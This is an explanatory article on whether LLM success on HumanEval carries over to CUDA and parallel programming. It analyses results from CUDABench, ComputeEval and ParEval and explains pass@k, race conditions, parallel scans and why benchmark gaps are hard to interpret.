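# Does strength on general coding benchmarks carry over to GPU programming?

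## What do HumanEval and GPU programming each ask of a model?

Large language models can write code from a plain-English description, and researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically marked tasks. One of the best known is HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI released in 2021. GPU programming is a narrower skill. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that runs thousands of small streams of instructions at once, and much of today's machine learning, scientific simulation and image processing depends on code written for it. Models that solve more than 90% of HumanEval have done much worse on GPU code. The two kinds of task involve rather different things, which affects how much to read into that gap.

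### A description, a function and some tests

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval to measure Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on public Python code from GitHub. The model receives a function's signature (its name and inputs) and a short description, often with an example or two, and writes the rest of the function. A script then runs the function on an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and the answer counts only if it passes them all. One problem is to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting from zero, so that [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12. This can be done in one line of Python, but Codex got it right in only about 17% of attempts, compared with 90% for a problem that adds one to every number in a list.

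Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contains solutions to many published exercises. They scored programs by running tests rather than comparing the text with a reference solution, because very different programs can do the same job. The score does not account for speed.

A model gives different answers to the same prompt from one attempt to the next. The usual score is therefore pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. Chen and colleagues generate n attempts per problem (they used 200), count the number c that pass, and compute

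$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{problems}}{\mathbb{E}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

where the E stands for the average over all problems. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, all come from the n − c failures. Say a model makes 20 attempts at one problem and 5 pass. For k = 1 the chance of drawing a failure is 15/20, so pass@1 is 0.25. For k = 3 there are 455 ways to draw three failures and 1,140 ways to draw any three attempts, so pass@3 is 1 − 455/1,140, or about 0.60. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.25)³, gives 0.58, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

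A large k assumes that someone can run the tests and pick out the answer that works. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt and 77.5% when any of 100 attempts could count. It solved 44.5% when the choice among the 100 was made without the tests, by taking the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability.

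NVIDIA's *Announcing ComputeEval, an Open Source Framework for Evaluating LLMs on CUDA* cites HumanEval as an inspiration for the company's own benchmark, which launched with 128 handmade problems and reports pass@1 and pass@3. ComputeEval scores models in much the same way as HumanEval, but it tests them on GPU code.

### How a GPU runs a program

CUDA is NVIDIA's extension of C++ for GPU code. A CUDA program starts on the computer's ordinary processor, copies data to the GPU and launches a kernel, a function that many threads execute at the same time. A thread is a single stream of instructions, and a launch often involves millions of them, according to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, a chapter of its CUDA guide. All threads run the same code, so each uses its own number to work out which part of the job to do. In the simplest kernels, no thread needs anything from another. To add two lists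 of a million numbers, for example, the programmer replaces the loop used in ordinary Python with a launch of a million threads, in which thread i adds the i-th pair.

Most kernels are more complicated, and in those the grouping of threads matters. The programmer divides the threads into blocks of equal size. Threads in the same block run on the same part of the chip and can cooperate. Blocks may run at the same time or one after another, in any order, so a block normally cannot wait for another block's result. Within a block, the hardware handles threads in groups of 32, which NVIDIA calls warps, and in CUDA's model the threads of a warp step through the code together.

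Memory has a similar layout. Global memory is large and comparatively slow, and every thread can reach it. Shared memory is a small, fast scratchpad that only the threads of one block can use. (The name misleads: the memory that all threads have in common is the global one.)

Threads that exchange data need synchronisation. The basic tool is a barrier, which in CUDA is the instruction `__syncthreads()`. Every thread in a block stops at the barrier until the others arrive. Without one, the programmer risks a race condition, in which two threads access the same memory location in no fixed order and at least one of them writes to it. The value left in memory then depends on which thread got there first.

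A GPU prompt can specify all these decisions or leave them to the model. *CUDABench* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents each task at three levels of detail. One task is to compute the Haar wavelet transform, a signal-processing routine, on 8,192 numbers. The most detailed prompt gives the formulas and prescribes 8 blocks of 512 threads. The middle one keeps the formulas and the 8 blocks but omits the thread count. The least detailed is one sentence that names the transform and its outputs.

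### One problem, written twice

The running minimum shows the difference on a small scale. The task is to replace each number in a list with the lowest number seen so far, so that [8, 6, -1, 7, 3, 4, 4] becomes [8, 6, -1, -1, -1, -1, -1]. The example comes from ParEval, the benchmark that Nichols, Davis and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Can Large Language Models Write Parallel Code?* and that sets each problem in both serial and parallel form. HumanEval has a near twin, a running maximum, and in Python either one is a beginner's loop:

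```python
def running_min(x):
    lowest = x[0]
    out = []
    for value in x:
        lowest = min(lowest, value)
        out.append(lowest)
    return out
```

The loop keeps all its state in one variable. This is an obstacle on a GPU because each step needs the result of the step before it. Giving the seven numbers to seven threads does not help if thread 6 has to wait for thread 5, which has to wait for thread 4.

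There is an old way around this. A computation that combines each element with everything before it is called a scan, and *Prefix Sum (Scan)* (Hwu, Kirk and El Hajj, 2022) lists the minimum among the operations it works for, along with sums and products. *Parallel Prefix Sum (Scan) with CUDA* (Harris, Sengupta and Owens) gives a simple parallel version that goes back to Hillis and Steele in 1986. Each thread handles one element. In the first round, it compares that element with the one directly to its left and keeps the lower. It does the same with the element 2 places to the left in the second round, and 4 places to the left in the third. Threads with nothing that far to their left copy their number unchanged.

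| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 6 | -1 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| After round 1 (1 place left) | 8 | 6 | -1 | -1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| After round 2 (2 places left) | 8 | 6 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | 3 |
| After round 3 (4 places left) | 8 | 6 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |

It works because the number of values each element covers doubles each round. After round 1, an element holds the minimum of two numbers, itself and one neighbour. After round 2 it holds the minimum of four, and after round 3 the minimum of eight, which is more than the list has. A list of a million numbers takes 20 rounds.

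The table applies only when all threads read the old row and write a new one in every round. Suppose the programmer keeps a single array to save memory. In round 1, thread 4 holds the value 3 and reads element 3. If it reads before thread 3 writes, it finds 7 and keeps its 3. If it reads afterwards, it finds -1 and writes -1. Either can happen with the same code and input, which is called a race.

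This race does not affect the final running minimum. A neighbour that has already updated can only bring in elements from further left, which belong in the answer anyway, and counting a number twice does not change a minimum. The race can make a running sum wrong, though. Element 4 should end at 8 + 6 - 1 + 7 + 3 = 23, but if thread 4 reads its neighbour's updated value in round 1, the -1 is counted twice and the result is 22.

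Leaving out the barrier between rounds can also give the wrong minimum. If thread 5 runs all three rounds before any other thread starts, it compares its 4 with elements 4, 3 and 1, which still hold 3, 7 and 6, and finishes with 3. It never reads element 2, which holds the -1, because the algorithm depends on other threads to pass that value along.

Harris and colleagues fix both problems by reading from one array and writing to another, with the arrays swapping roles after every round and a barrier at each swap. However, unlike their pseudocode, their printed CUDA listing adds the neighbour's value to whatever the output array already holds, which in the first round is uninitialised memory.

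Tests can miss mistakes of this kind. Seven threads fit into one warp, and if they move in step they all read before any of them writes, so the single-array version can give the right answer on seven numbers and still fail on seven thousand. Under NVIDIA's formal rules, the *CUDA C++ Memory Model*, any data race, even one that happens to be harmless, makes the program's behaviour undefined, so the compiler may do anything with it. Professionals make these mistakes too. *SuperCollider* (Stephenson, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an NVIDIA tool that inserts random delays to expose races, reports more than 90 in CUDA libraries and benchmarks, and one in the CUDA Programming Guide itself. A benchmark that runs a kernel and compares its output with a reference will therefore sometimes pass a program that a careful reviewer would reject.

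A long list requires no change to the Python loop, but it complicates the GPU version further, because the barrier works only inside a block and a block holds a limited number of threads. Harris and colleagues therefore cut a long array into pieces, scan each piece in its own block, scan the blocks' totals, and then correct every piece. With [8, 6, -1, 7] in one block and [3, 4, 4] in another, the first step gives [8, 6, -1, -1] and [3, 3, 3]. Every element of the second block then has to be corrected to -1, the first block's lowest value.

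### Why correct code can be slow

A kernel has to be fast as well as correct, since the usual reason to write one is that the serial program takes too long. The three-round method makes 14 comparisons on the seven numbers (6, then 5, then 3), while the loop makes 7. On a million numbers, the method makes about 20 million comparisons and the loop makes one million. The extra work would add no time if every element had its own processor, but no GPU has a million processors, so it has to do much of that work in turns. Harris and colleagues also describe a second algorithm, which passes partial results up and then down a tree and needs only about two additions per element, however long the array is. It is considerably harder to write. It was also slow on the GPUs of the day, because up to 16 threads kept trying to access the same section of shared memory at once and had to wait, until Harris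 and colleagues rearranged the data.

Memory traffic can affect a GPU program's speed more than arithmetic does. A GPU fetches global memory in chunks of 32 bytes, and an ordinary number takes 4. When the 32 threads of a warp read neighbouring numbers, four chunks serve them all. When the numbers lie 32 bytes or more apart, every thread needs its own chunk, and the GPU moves 1,024 bytes to use 128 of them, or 12.5%. NVIDIA's *Writing SIMT Kernels* gives the example of a matrix transpose, which swaps rows and columns. Its first kernel produces the right answer and reads efficiently along the rows, but it writes down the columns, which is the worst case. NVIDIA improves it by passing small tiles of the matrix through shared memory, with a barrier between loading and storing. The threads' requests to shared memory then queue up, which NVIDIA fixes by declaring the scratch array one column wider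 than the data needs. A programmer has to know the hardware to think of that extra column, and a kernel without it would still pass a test that checks only correctness.

### Two meanings of transfer

The claim that coding ability "transfers" from HumanEval to GPU code can mean that models succeed about as often on both, or that the models that do best on one also do best on the other. Suppose models A, B and C solve 95%, 90% and 85% of HumanEval and 60%, 50% and 40% of a GPU benchmark. Their success rates drop by at least 35 points, but their ranking stays the same, so the model with the highest HumanEval score is still the best choice for the GPU benchmark. If instead all three score within a point or two of 90% on both tests, but in a different order, their success rates carry over and their ranking does not.

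Zhu and colleagues conclude from success rates that general coding skill does not directly generalise to CUDA. GPT-5.2's pass@1 on their CUDA tasks was 79.8% with the most detailed prompts and 60.8% with the least detailed, while earlier models such as GPT-5 had scored above 90% on HumanEval. But the two sets of problems are different, and harder problems would lower the score even if the difficulty had nothing to do with GPUs.

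Comparing rankings requires a different measure, usually a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and -1 when one reverses the other. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports rank correlations for ten base models, which have not yet had the training that makes them useful as assistants. Their HumanEval scores had a rank correlation of -0.394 with their scores, after that training, on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real bugs in Python projects. With only ten models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance, so it is safer to read it as no visible relation than as a reversal. For the same ten models, scores on RepoBench, which tests code completion across the files of a project, had a rank correlation of 0.830 with the SWE-bench Verified scores.

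None of that is GPU code, but it shows that rankings can fail to carry over even within ordinary programming. In a smaller example that *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) calls suggestive, Qwen3-32B beats Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on SWE-bench but does substantially worse on a code completion test. The paper also finds that models of clearly different strength tend to keep their order on most tasks. Rankings are less reliable when headline scores are close, which is when a buyer would most want the benchmark to help.

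## How large is the reported gap, and what is being compared?

CUDABench (Zhu et al., March 2026) reports the gap most directly. Its 500 tasks come from open-source GPU code, including NVIDIA's CUDA sample programs and the operators of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. They cover linear algebra, deep learning, image processing, data analytics, signal processing, and a mixed group of scientific simulation and finance. Each task comes with a reference kernel and a script that generates random input. A model's kernel passes if it compiles and its output matches the reference output within a tolerance.

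Each task has three prompts, called Levels 1 to 3. Level 1 describes the algorithm and adds guidance on threads and memory. Level 2 describes only the algorithm. Level 3 gives little more than the task's name, so the model has to come up with the algorithm itself.

The 500 tasks probably cover only about 100 different kernels, because Zhu and colleagues define five input sizes for each kernel and each prompt fixes one size. A model that gets a kernel wrong for 512 numbers will often get it wrong for 8,192 too. If the five sizes always passed or failed together, a score of 60% would have a standard error of about 5 points, compared with 2 points for 500 unrelated tasks. Differences of a few points between models are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

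The seven models that Zhu and colleagues tested came out between September and December 2025. All figures are percentages of tasks.

| Model | Level 1, one attempt | Level 2, one attempt | Level 3, one attempt | Level 3, three attempts | Level 3, compile rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.8 | 82.8 | 63.2 | 69.8 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.0 | 77.6 | 59.4 | 68.6 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning effort) | 79.8 | 75.2 | 60.8 | 70.6 | 92.4 |
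| Qwen3 Max | 76.8 | 73.8 | 50.6 | 61.0 | 92.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 69.8 | 53.8 | 49.0 | 63.2 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 49.8 | 61.4 | 96.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 55.2 | 57.6 | 42.6 | 59.8 | 86.6 |

At every level, at least 99% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's kernels compiled, but more than a third of its Level 3 kernels compiled and then gave a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models have largely mastered CUDA's syntax and fail on harder problems such as thread synchronisation and memory boundaries. Their error breakdown cannot confirm that these problems cause the failures, because it puts all kernels with wrong output in one category, whether the cause is a race condition or a wrong constant.

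Most of the drop comes from taking away the algorithm. Claude lost 3 points when the GPU guidance disappeared and almost 20 more when the description of the algorithm did. GPT-5.2 lost about 5 and then 14. MiniMax-M2.1 did slightly better without the guidance. If ignorance of GPUs were the main problem, one would expect the loss of GPU guidance to hurt most, and for six of the seven models it did not. (Kimi K2 Thinking lost 16 points between Levels 1 and 2, but its compile rate fell by even more, from 82.6% to 64.8%.)

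Extra attempts help less than one might expect. With three tries per task, Claude reached 90.0% at Level 1, 86.6% at Level 2 and 69.8% at Level 3, and GPT-5.2 reached 88.6%, 85.0% and 70.6%. If Claude had the same 63.2% chance of success on each try at every Level 3 task, three tries would solve 95% of them. Instead, it failed all three tries on about 30% of the tasks, so its errors are concentrated in particular tasks. This could happen because the model does not know an algorithm, or because the prompt lacks a necessary detail and the model tends to fill the gap in the same wrong way each time.

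Failure rates also vary widely by domain. At Level 3, GPT-5.2 failed 8.0% of the linear algebra tasks, while Claude failed 85.0% of those in scientific simulation and finance. These figures come from different models, but 85.0% is also well above Claude's 37% failure rate over all domains.

Some of the scores are fragile. When the tests were run on an RTX 4090 graphics card instead of an A40, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 64.0% at Level 1 and Qwen3 Max's score did not change, but Kimi K2 Thinking fell from 69.8% to 51.5%. *From Tokens to Regions* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rerun of Level 1 a few months later by an overlapping team. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 66.6%, close to its earlier result. GLM-5.1, a model from April 2026, solved 15.6%, and 16.8% of its kernels compiled. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a much smaller and older model, solved 35.2%.

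GLM-5.1's compile failures seem more likely to come from the length or format of its answers than from limited knowledge of CUDA. More than 90% of its kernels that compiled were correct, and it wrote over 8,000 tokens (word fragments) per task on average, more than any other model in the comparison.

### Where the 90% comes from

To argue that general coding strength does not carry over to GPU programming, Zhu and colleagues compare these scores with GPT-5's result of over 90% on HumanEval. They also infer that models lack domain knowledge and CUDA expertise, because scores are lowest on Level 3, where the model has to supply the algorithm.

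The paper gives no real source for the HumanEval figure. The sentence that contains it cites only the 2021 paper that introduced HumanEval, four years before GPT-5 existed. The figure is still correct. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, measured GPT-5 at 95.7% on HumanEval when they asked it directly for code, and they also tested it on five other sets of Python problems. The table compares its scores with those of the small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, again in percent and for a single attempt.

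| Python benchmark | Kind of problem | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | short functions | 95.7 | 78.1 |
| CodeHarmony | problems that a language model wrote from open-source code | 68.0 | 60.1 |
| MBPP | beginners' exercises | 58.0 | 57.2 |
| MHPP | longer handmade problems | 57.1 | 8.6 |
| OpenEval | problems that need several steps of logic | 51.1 | 39.3 |
| BigCodeBench | tasks that combine many function calls | 29.1 | 18.2 |

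GPT-5 scored at least 27 points lower on every other Python benchmark than on HumanEval. The drop from 95.7% on HumanEval to 60.8% on CUDABench therefore does not show that Python skill fails to carry over to CUDA, because the model scored even lower, 57.1%, on MHPP, which also tests Python. HumanEval is an easy test for models of this generation. Its problems have also been on the public web since 2021, so later models may have seen the answers in training.

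(The BigCodeBench scores are all multiples of 1/148. That suggests Jin and colleagues used the benchmark's 148-task hard subset, although they describe the full set of about 1,140.)

A low score can result from hard problems or from flaws in the exercises. MHPP's descriptions average 168 words, and a typical solution runs to 15 lines. GPT-5 solved 57% of it and the small model 9%, as one would expect of hard problems. MBPP has beginners' exercises with about three tests each. On these, GPT-5 beat the small model by less than one point and GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the study, by only 5 points. When such different models score about the same on easy material, the limit probably lies in the exercises themselves, for example in descriptions that omit something the tests check.

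The language could also matter, since HumanEval is in Python and CUDA extends C++. Jin and colleagues ran GPT-5 on HumanEval-XL, which puts HumanEval problems into twelve languages. It scored 95.0% in JavaScript and Perl and 72.5% in Swift. They don't report C++, so we can't tell from these results how much moving to C++ alone would lower the score. In Python, HumanEval's original language, GPT-5 scored only 75.0%, near the bottom. That is 21 points below its score on the original HumanEval, and GPT-5.2's Level 2 score on CUDABench is below that same HumanEval score by about as much.

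The gap almost disappears if general coding is measured with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects, which is a more realistic test than HumanEval. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reports a score of 74.9% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 scored 75.2% at CUDABench's Level 2. The match is a coincidence, because the tasks have little in common and on SWE-bench a model works inside a whole code repository.

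The size of the gap depends on the prompt too. Compared with GPT-5's 95.7% on HumanEval, GPT-5.2 scores 16 points lower at Level 1, 21 at Level 2 and 35 at Level 3. Level 2 is the closest match to HumanEval, whose prompts describe what a function should return and leave the implementation to the model. Level 1 prompts give more help and Level 3 prompts give less. Even the 21-point gap includes the effect of using different problems, which matched pairs like ParEval's remove.

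### What the Level 3 prompts leave out

The claim that models lack domain knowledge rests mainly on the drop between Levels 2 and 3, and the Haar wavelet prompts cast doubt on it. The Haar transform separates the coarse shape of a signal from its fine detail. It takes the numbers in pairs and replaces each pair (x, y) with a scaled sum, called the approximation, and a scaled difference, called the detail. It then repeats this on the approximations, which form a signal half as long.

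In the Level 1 and Level 2 prompts, the detail is (x − y)/√2 and the approximation is (x + y)/√2. The one-sentence Level 3 prompt has no formula and lists the outputs only as "detail coefficients and block-wise approximations". A programmer who divides by 2 instead of √2 gets different numbers from the pair (3, 1):

| | Detail | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by √2 | 2/√2 ≈ 1.414 | 4/√2 ≈ 2.828 |
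| Dividing by 2 | 2/2 = 1 | 4/2 = 2 |

Both versions keep all the information. You can recover the original pair from the second as 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1, and from the first as (2.828 + 1.414)/√2 = 3 and (2.828 − 1.414)/√2 = 1. Dividing by √2 has the advantage of preserving the sum of squares (9 + 1 before, 8 + 2 after), while dividing by 2 makes each approximation a plain average.

Working software uses both scaling factors. NVIDIA's sample program, in the file *dwtHaar1D kernel*, multiplies by 1/√2. Intel's signal-processing library defines the Haar transform with coefficients of 1/2, and Android's *kernel wavelet haar*, which also runs on GPUs, divides by 2. A model that followed Intel's definition at Level 3 would write a legitimate Haar transform but still fail, because the difference between 1 and 1.414 exceeds any sensible tolerance.

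The mismatch grows with each round of the transform. CUDABench's version splits the 8,192 numbers into 8 blocks of 1,024, and reducing a block to a single approximation takes ten rounds. The two results differ by a factor of √2 after one round and 32 after ten.

A model has to guess more than the scaling. The Level 3 prompt gives neither the number of blocks nor the order of the details. A program with 16 blocks would return 16 final approximations where the reference has 8. The reference puts the details from the first round in the second half of the output array, so a program that put them in the first half would fail even if every value were correct. Eight blocks of 1,024 numbers produce 8,184 details, which go into an array of 8,192, and even the two more detailed prompts don't specify what goes in the remaining eight places.

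It is uncertain how far this applies to the other tasks, partly because Zhu and colleagues describe Level 3 in two ways. When defining the levels, they write that the model gets only the task's name, but when discussing the results, they write that it also gets the input and output formats. The Haar prompt falls between the two, with a signal length but no output layout. Zhu and colleagues updated the dataset on Hugging Face in May 2026, after the paper appeared, so its current wording may differ from the wording used for the published scores.

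A missing format would affect some tasks more than others. Chen, Zhu and colleagues print CUDABench's Level 1 prompt for batch normalisation, a step in neural networks that rescales each column of a matrix, then multiplies it by one parameter and adds another. The prompt puts the multipliers in the first 2,048 elements of a second matrix and the added values in the next 2,048. That matrix has more than four million elements, and the kernel does not use the rest. A programmer could not work out this layout from knowing batch normalisation. If the Level 3 prompt omits it, the task is close to impossible for any model that has not seen the reference code.

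The prompts do not explain every failure. Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe a model with extra training on CUDA code that attempted this task with the full Level 1 prompt. Its kernel compiled but averaged over the wrong dimension, so the output was nearly constant, even though the prompt specified that each column needed its own mean and variance. Errors like that must account for many of the Level 1 failures, which range from 14% of tasks for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 45% for MiniMax-M2.1.

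Some Level 3 tasks are fair. Black–Scholes, an example Zhu and colleagues mention, has a standard formula for option prices, and a language model that cannot recall it lacks relevant knowledge. On the Haar task, a model could pass by remembering NVIDIA's sample, which is in one of the collections that CUDABench draws on, but this would show knowledge of only one particular program.

The differences between domains fit both explanations. A matrix transpose has one right answer, so its name almost fully specifies the task. The result of a physics simulation depends on the grid, the size of the time step and the treatment of the edges, none of which can be inferred from its name. Claude would therefore do badly on simulation if it did not know the algorithms, but also if it knew them well and had to guess the settings. Telling these explanations apart would require running Level 3 again with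 the output format and constants specified and the algorithm still left out. Until then, the 14 to 20 points that Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lost between Levels 2 and 3 are better read as an upper limit on the points lost to missing knowledge.

### How ComputeEval's scores moved with its problems

NVIDIA's ComputeEval shows how much the choice of problems matters even when one organisation does all the testing. On the 128 problems in its first release in 2025, NVIDIA found that OpenAI's o3-mini solved 61% in one attempt and 74% when allowed three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 54% and 60% respectively. NVIDIA also reported that models sometimes failed to follow basic instructions in CUDA that they could follow in other languages. This observation points directly to a weakness specific to CUDA, but NVIDIA gave no figure for it.

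Later that year the company added more than 100 problems, bringing the total to 232. The new problems were deliberately harder and required newer CUDA features, such as operations within a single warp and the specialised matrix units that NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores. NVIDIA's *Benchmarking LLMs on AI-Generated CUDA Code with ComputeEval 2025.2* gives seven models' scores on both releases, and all seven scored lower on the newer one. The last column below is an estimate that assumes all 128 old problems stayed in the set and each model solved as many of them as before.

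| Model | First release (128 problems) | Second release (232 problems) | Added problems only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 55% | 44% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning effort) | 61% | 58% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 44% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47% | 34% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 38% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-20B (low reasoning effort) | 41% | 33% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 40% | 34% | 27% |

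NVIDIA attributes the decline to harder problems rather than weaker models, which is surely right. But differences in problem difficulty could also explain any gap between HumanEval and CUDA scores, since adding 104 problems to a single CUDA benchmark lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score by 9 points. The new problems also affected models unequally. Claude Sonnet 4 led GPT-5 by 3 points on the first release and trailed it by 3 on the second, although both differences are small enough to be chance.

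These results also allow a comparison that CUDABench does not, because GPT-5 has scores on both general coding and GPU programming benchmarks. It solved 95.7% of HumanEval in Jin and colleagues' tests and 58.2% of the second ComputeEval release in NVIDIA's, a gap of 37.5 points. The gap would be about 35 points on the first release and perhaps 41 on only the problems added in the second. On MHPP, which is all Python, GPT-5 scored 57.1%, about one point below its ComputeEval result.

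Changing how much a model reasons before it answers can change its score more than switching to the new problems did. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B solved 33% of the 232 problems at its low reasoning setting, 42% at medium and 55% at high. A gap measured at one setting could therefore be about 20 points wider or narrower at another.

ComputeEval has since grown to 406 problems. Inspect Evals' *ComputeEval*, part of a public collection of AI tests hosted by the UK government, reports that GPT-5.2 solved 60.3% of the latest release and the much smaller GPT-5 nano solved 45.3%, each with a standard error of about 2.5 points. GPT-5 scored 58.2% on the earlier release, but the problems have changed since then, so comparing its score with GPT-5.2's doesn't show how much better the newer model is at CUDA.

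Inspect Evals can also mark working code as wrong. Some problems require particular CUDA functions, and a solution without them counts as wrong even if it passes every test. If the computer's CUDA software is too old for a problem, the scorer skips the problem and marks it as incorrect. HumanEval has no such rules. Scoring rules also affect results in *CUDABeaver* (2026), a CUDA debugging benchmark with 213 tasks, where stricter speed requirements lowered the reported success rate by up to 40 points.

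## Does the gap remain when the same problem is set in serial and in parallel code?

The gap between HumanEval and CUDABench scores reflects differences in problems, language and prompts as well as the step from serial to parallel code. A matched test isolates that step by setting the same problem twice, once for serial code and once for parallel. A vague description or hard mathematics lowers both scores, so most of its effect cancels out when you subtract one from the other.

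ParEval, the 2024 benchmark that supplied the running-minimum example, sets the same problems in serial and in parallel code. It also lists the models' HumanEval scores, taken from other projects. All figures are percentages for a single attempt.

| Model | HumanEval | ParEval, serial | ParEval, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 37.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.5 | 76.0 | 39.6 |

GPT-4's parallel score is 46 points below its HumanEval score, but 8 of those points have nothing to do with parallel code. For GPT-3.5 the difference is 22 points, while the gap is 36 when the same problems are set in serial and in parallel code. Comparing parallel scores with HumanEval therefore overstates the gap for GPT-4 and understates it for GPT-3.5.

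### ParEval's seven forms

ParEval has 60 problems, five in each of twelve types: sorting, scans, dense and sparse linear algebra, searching, reductions (such as sums), histograms, stencils (which update each grid point from its neighbours), graphs, geometry, Fourier transforms, and applying one function to every element. Nichols and colleagues varied the standard exercises, for instance by asking for a prefix sum in reverse, so that models could not copy a solution from their training data.

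Each problem has seven prompts, one for each way of running the code, which makes 420 prompts in total. One problem is to take the smaller number from each pair in two lists and add up the results. For [3, 4, 0, 2, 3] and [2, 5, 3, 1, 7], the smaller numbers are 2, 4, 0, 1 and 3, and the answer is 10. The core of an OpenMP solution looks like this:

```cpp
double sum = 0.0;
#pragma omp parallel for reduction(+:sum)
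for (size_t i = 0; i < x.size(); ++i) {
    sum += std::min(x[i], y[i]);
}
```

Without the second line, this is the serial solution. That line makes the compiler split the loop among several threads, give each thread its own running total and add the totals at the end. The other forms need more changes.

| Form | How the code runs | What changes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Serial C++ | One core does each step in turn | Nothing |
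| OpenMP | Threads on one machine share its memory | One added line |
| MPI | Separate processes, often on different machines, each have their own memory and exchange messages | Each process sums its part of the lists, then a message call combines the partial sums |
| MPI+OpenMP | Each MPI process runs several OpenMP threads | Both changes above |
| Kokkos | A C++ library runs the programmer's loops on processors or GPUs (ParEval used processor threads) | A call to the library's parallel sum replaces the loop |
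| CUDA | Many threads run a kernel on an NVIDIA GPU | Each thread handles one pair, and the threads need a safe way to add to a common total |
| HIP | AMD's close equivalent of CUDA, for its own GPUs | The same as in CUDA |

Nichols and colleagues generated 20 answers per prompt, ran them and compared the output with that of a handwritten serial solution. An answer failed if it did not compile, took longer than three minutes or did not use the form the prompt asked for.

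### The results in 2024

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the best models that Nichols and colleagues tested, both solved about half as many parallel prompts as serial ones. *HPC-Coder-V2* (Chaturvedi, Nichols and colleagues, 2024) gives ParEval scores for fifteen models, including three that the team had trained further on parallel code. All fifteen scored lower on the parallel prompts than on the serial ones, by between 31 and 44 points. With only 60 serial problems, a single score could easily be off by about five points, but the gaps are much larger than that.

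Results differ widely among the six parallel forms. GPT-4 solved 60% of the OpenMP prompts, against 76% of the serial ones. Given its average over all six forms, it must have solved about 33% on the other five. For the larger models, Kokkos came just behind OpenMP, CUDA and HIP were next, and the two forms with MPI were usually the worst. Nichols and colleagues suggest that, in general, models make more mistakes on forms whose code differs more from serial code. OpenMP often needs one extra line, while an MPI programmer has to decide which process holds which data and when to send it.

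Models did best at applying one function to every element, the simplest case, and generally did well on reductions and searches. They did worst on sparse linear algebra. A sparse matrix is mostly zeros, so programs store only the nonzero entries and their positions, and the work is hard to divide evenly because some rows have many more of these entries than others. Scans, such as the running minimum, were also among the weakest types, which surprised Nichols and colleagues because parallel scans are well known and both OpenMP and MPI provide them. However, a low score for a problem type may not be due to parallelism, since some problems are harder in serial code too, as a Fourier transform is compared with doubling every number in a list.

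### Starting from a correct solution

A model can fail a parallel prompt because it cannot solve the problem or because it cannot turn a solution into parallel code. Nichols and colleagues tested the second ability separately by including a correct solution in the prompt and asking for it in another form. The translations were serial to OpenMP, serial to MPI, and CUDA to Kokkos.

The smaller models improved most. CodeLlama-7B, an open model from Meta, solved 20% of the OpenMP prompts from the description alone and 52% when it also had the serial solution. It solved 48% of the serial prompts. If writing OpenMP code consists of solving the problem and then parallelising the solution, and success at the two steps is independent, the model should solve about 0.48 × 0.52, or 25%, of the OpenMP prompts from the description alone, which is not far from the actual 20%. The steps are probably not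 independent, since a problem that is easy to solve is likely to be easy to parallelise. On this account, the model often had no working algorithm to parallelise, but it also got the parallel step wrong about half the time when it had one.

GPT-3.5 did no better at OpenMP with the serial solution than without it, and neither GPT model did better at Kokkos after seeing CUDA code. All the models did better at MPI when they translated from serial code. Serial code contains nothing about MPI, so the improvement must have come from seeing the algorithm or a more exact statement of the problem.

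The Maryland group behind ParEval concluded that models translate parallel code better than they write it from scratch, but not reliably. The University of Maryland's *Parallel Code Foundry* also describes a follow-up, ParEval-Repo, in which models translate whole programs and found it very difficult even to produce code that compiles. Coding agents have since done better in at least a few cases. *ParaCodex* (2026) reports that an agent correctly translated all four ParEval kernels it attempted from CUDA to OpenMP, judged on the code alone, but four kernels are too few to estimate a success rate.

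### What ParEval leaves open

ParEval marks a program wrong if it ignores the requested form, so a model that answers an OpenMP prompt with a plain serial loop gets no credit even if its output is correct. The rule is sensible, but it means that some of the gap may come from models that did not follow the instruction. ParEval checks the form by searching the program for certain text, so a program could pass this check by including an OpenMP directive that does nothing useful.

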